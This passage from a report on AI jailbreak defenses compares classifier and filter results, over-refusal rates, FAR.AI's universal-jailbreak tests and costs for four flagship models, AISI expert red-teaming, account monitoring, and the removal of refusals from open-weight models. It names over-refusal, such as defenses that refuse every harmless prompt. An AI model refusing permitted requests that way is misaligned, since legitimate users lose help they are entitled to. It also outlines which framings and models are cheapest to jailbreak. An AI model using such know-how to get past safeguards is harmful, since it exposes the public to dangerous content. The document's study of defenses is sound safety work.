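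The savings are large, but the evidence that the last system is safer than the first is weaker than it appears from the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards for attackers changed between some of the tests.

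No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A result from paid participants therefore doesn't establish the limit of what experts can do.

Disguising a prompt can make the model's answer worse even when the attack succeeds. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that made Claude Opus 4 work with disguised text. Its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The *AI Security Leaderboard* cites later research finding that this drop disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

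### Comparisons of defenses

Many other defenses have low attack success rates only because they refuse too much. Damianakis and Psounis compared 16 defenses on a mix of unsafe and harmless prompts. Without a defense, the model complied with 2.51% of the unsafe prompts and refused 8.00% of the harmless ones. Prompt Guard cut compliance with unsafe prompts to zero, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Erase-and-Check also reached zero, but it refused 46.8% of the harmless prompts. Self Eval refused the fewest harmless prompts, 5.20%, but allowed unsafe answers to 3.52% of the unsafe ones, slightly more than with no defense.

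A defense can also make a model less safe. With Aligner, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 23.81% and over-refusal doubled to 16.40%. The prompts were mostly plain, so these figures are better evidence of side effects than of protection from jailbreaks.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) reports a larger test of a rule-based defense, covering 33 models and more than 849,000 responses to malicious prompts with the defense and as many without it. A judge scored each response for harm from 0 to 10. The share scoring 8 or more was 49.8% without the defense and 26.9% with it. This reduction is useful, but the paper recommends the method only as one layer among several.

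Layered filters can be very effective if they miss different attacks. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. But a framing that gets past one filter may also get past the next. In one test in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), an input check stopped 85.6% of attacks, and adding an output check raised this only to 87.8%. The second check caught about 15% of the attacks that the first missed. The input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check 3.6, a long delay for an ordinary chat.

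*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared defenses that act at different stages and found that none was best in every setting. Well-chosen combinations did better, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. But the paper measured usefulness mainly by quality on ordinary tasks, and a model can maintain that quality while refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off between protection, usability and efficiency in six filters for systems that act in a physical environment.

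### The cost of breaking four flagship models

Results like these are hard to compare because each team uses its own models and attacks. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in mid-2026. Its catalogue contains 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. They include roleplay, false authority, encodings and translations.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly. Experts reviewed the technical half, but they agreed less about the chemistry and explosives requests than about the others.

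There were more than 100 million ways to combine the techniques, far too many to test, so the researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They screened each one on a few requests and ran only the most successful on the full set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
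|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker's cost for cyber requests on Grok was only $24. This figure assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

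The result is strong evidence that a flagship model can resist known framings. FAR.AI attributes the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. But FAR.AI sent its requests through each company's service, so the result can't show how much of the protection came from training and how much from filters.

A count of zero also doesn't prove that a model has no universal jailbreaks. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which FAR.AI says can be especially effective against well-defended systems. Its automatic judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample, though it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes.

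The ranking doesn't account for over-refusal, so a company could improve its position by blocking most questions about chemistry, including those from students and safety inspectors. A fuller comparison would also test each model on harmless requests in the same framings and report both results.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer, either. Ten of the expert-chosen combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar number of universal jailbreaks or more.

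### Universal jailbreaks in every system

FAR.AI measures how well models resist a fixed set of techniques, while experts at the UK's AISI keep working on a system until they get past its safeguards. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems usually answered almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on one model. Jailbreaking a model released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. This is progress, but the comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects.

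Protection against jailbreaks can be narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Davies attributes the improvement in protection mainly to companies' investment in defenses, not to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks.

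Results from expert testing and from fixed techniques need to be read together. In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 around the end of June and found no universal jailbreaks. The updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed techniques may have been too weak to find what AISI's experts found.

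Similarly, CybersecAsia reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic then updated a classifier, which it said blocked that method more than 99% of the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

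Developers and attackers therefore keep responding to each other. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defenses improve and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. On this view, the useful measure of a defense is how much time and skill it takes to defeat. Making one model harder to break may achieve little if attackers can switch to another with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

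### Checking accounts and identities

Monitoring accounts makes repeated attempts riskier. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

With unlimited attempts and no monitoring, the same attacker would eventually succeed. Monitoring can also connect requests that look harmless on their own, as it did when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in 2025. Its main weakness is that an attacker can open another account unless the company checks who is opening it.

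Identity checks address the fifth explanation by adding facts that the text can't supply. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people asking about a dangerous technique is malicious, and a check admits 90% of honest applicants but only 1% of malicious ones. About 1 in 90,000 of the people admitted would be malicious. A rate that low could justify giving them information too risky to give everyone, though the risk would still be too high for help with a mass-casualty weapon.

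The same check would turn away 10% of honest applicants. Novelists, students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than employees of large laboratories. Verifying someone's employer also doesn't show what they will do with the answer. Trusted-user programs therefore suit a few dangerous specialties better than ordinary chat.

### Open weights and missing knowledge

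Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, account monitoring or identity checks. AISI reports that basic techniques can also remove the model's trained refusals cheaply, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

Deeper training doesn't yet solve this problem. Chua and colleagues found that someone with access to the weights could undo HARC by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. HARC's change to the model is small and targeted, which preserves the model's other abilities but also makes the change easier to reverse.

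Removing dangerous material from the training data could protect a model for longer. If a model has never learned the plum cake recipe, a user can't get it by removing the model's refusals. The method doesn't depend on why framings work, because the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal.

Removal is harder when a dangerous skill depends on ordinary knowledge, as hacking depends on programming. A model that knows how software works could infer some of what the removed documents contained. Removal may work better for narrow facts that are hard to infer and have few harmless uses. AISI describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can prevent dangerous abilities while preserving benign ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method can be in practice. Even after removal, a user could give the model the missing documents in a prompt or let it search for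 them.

Even temporary protection is useful if people use the time well. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and malicious users gaining easy access to it. In that time, governments and companies can repair vulnerable systems or prepare other defenses. For cyberattacks, the buffer may be getting shorter. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.
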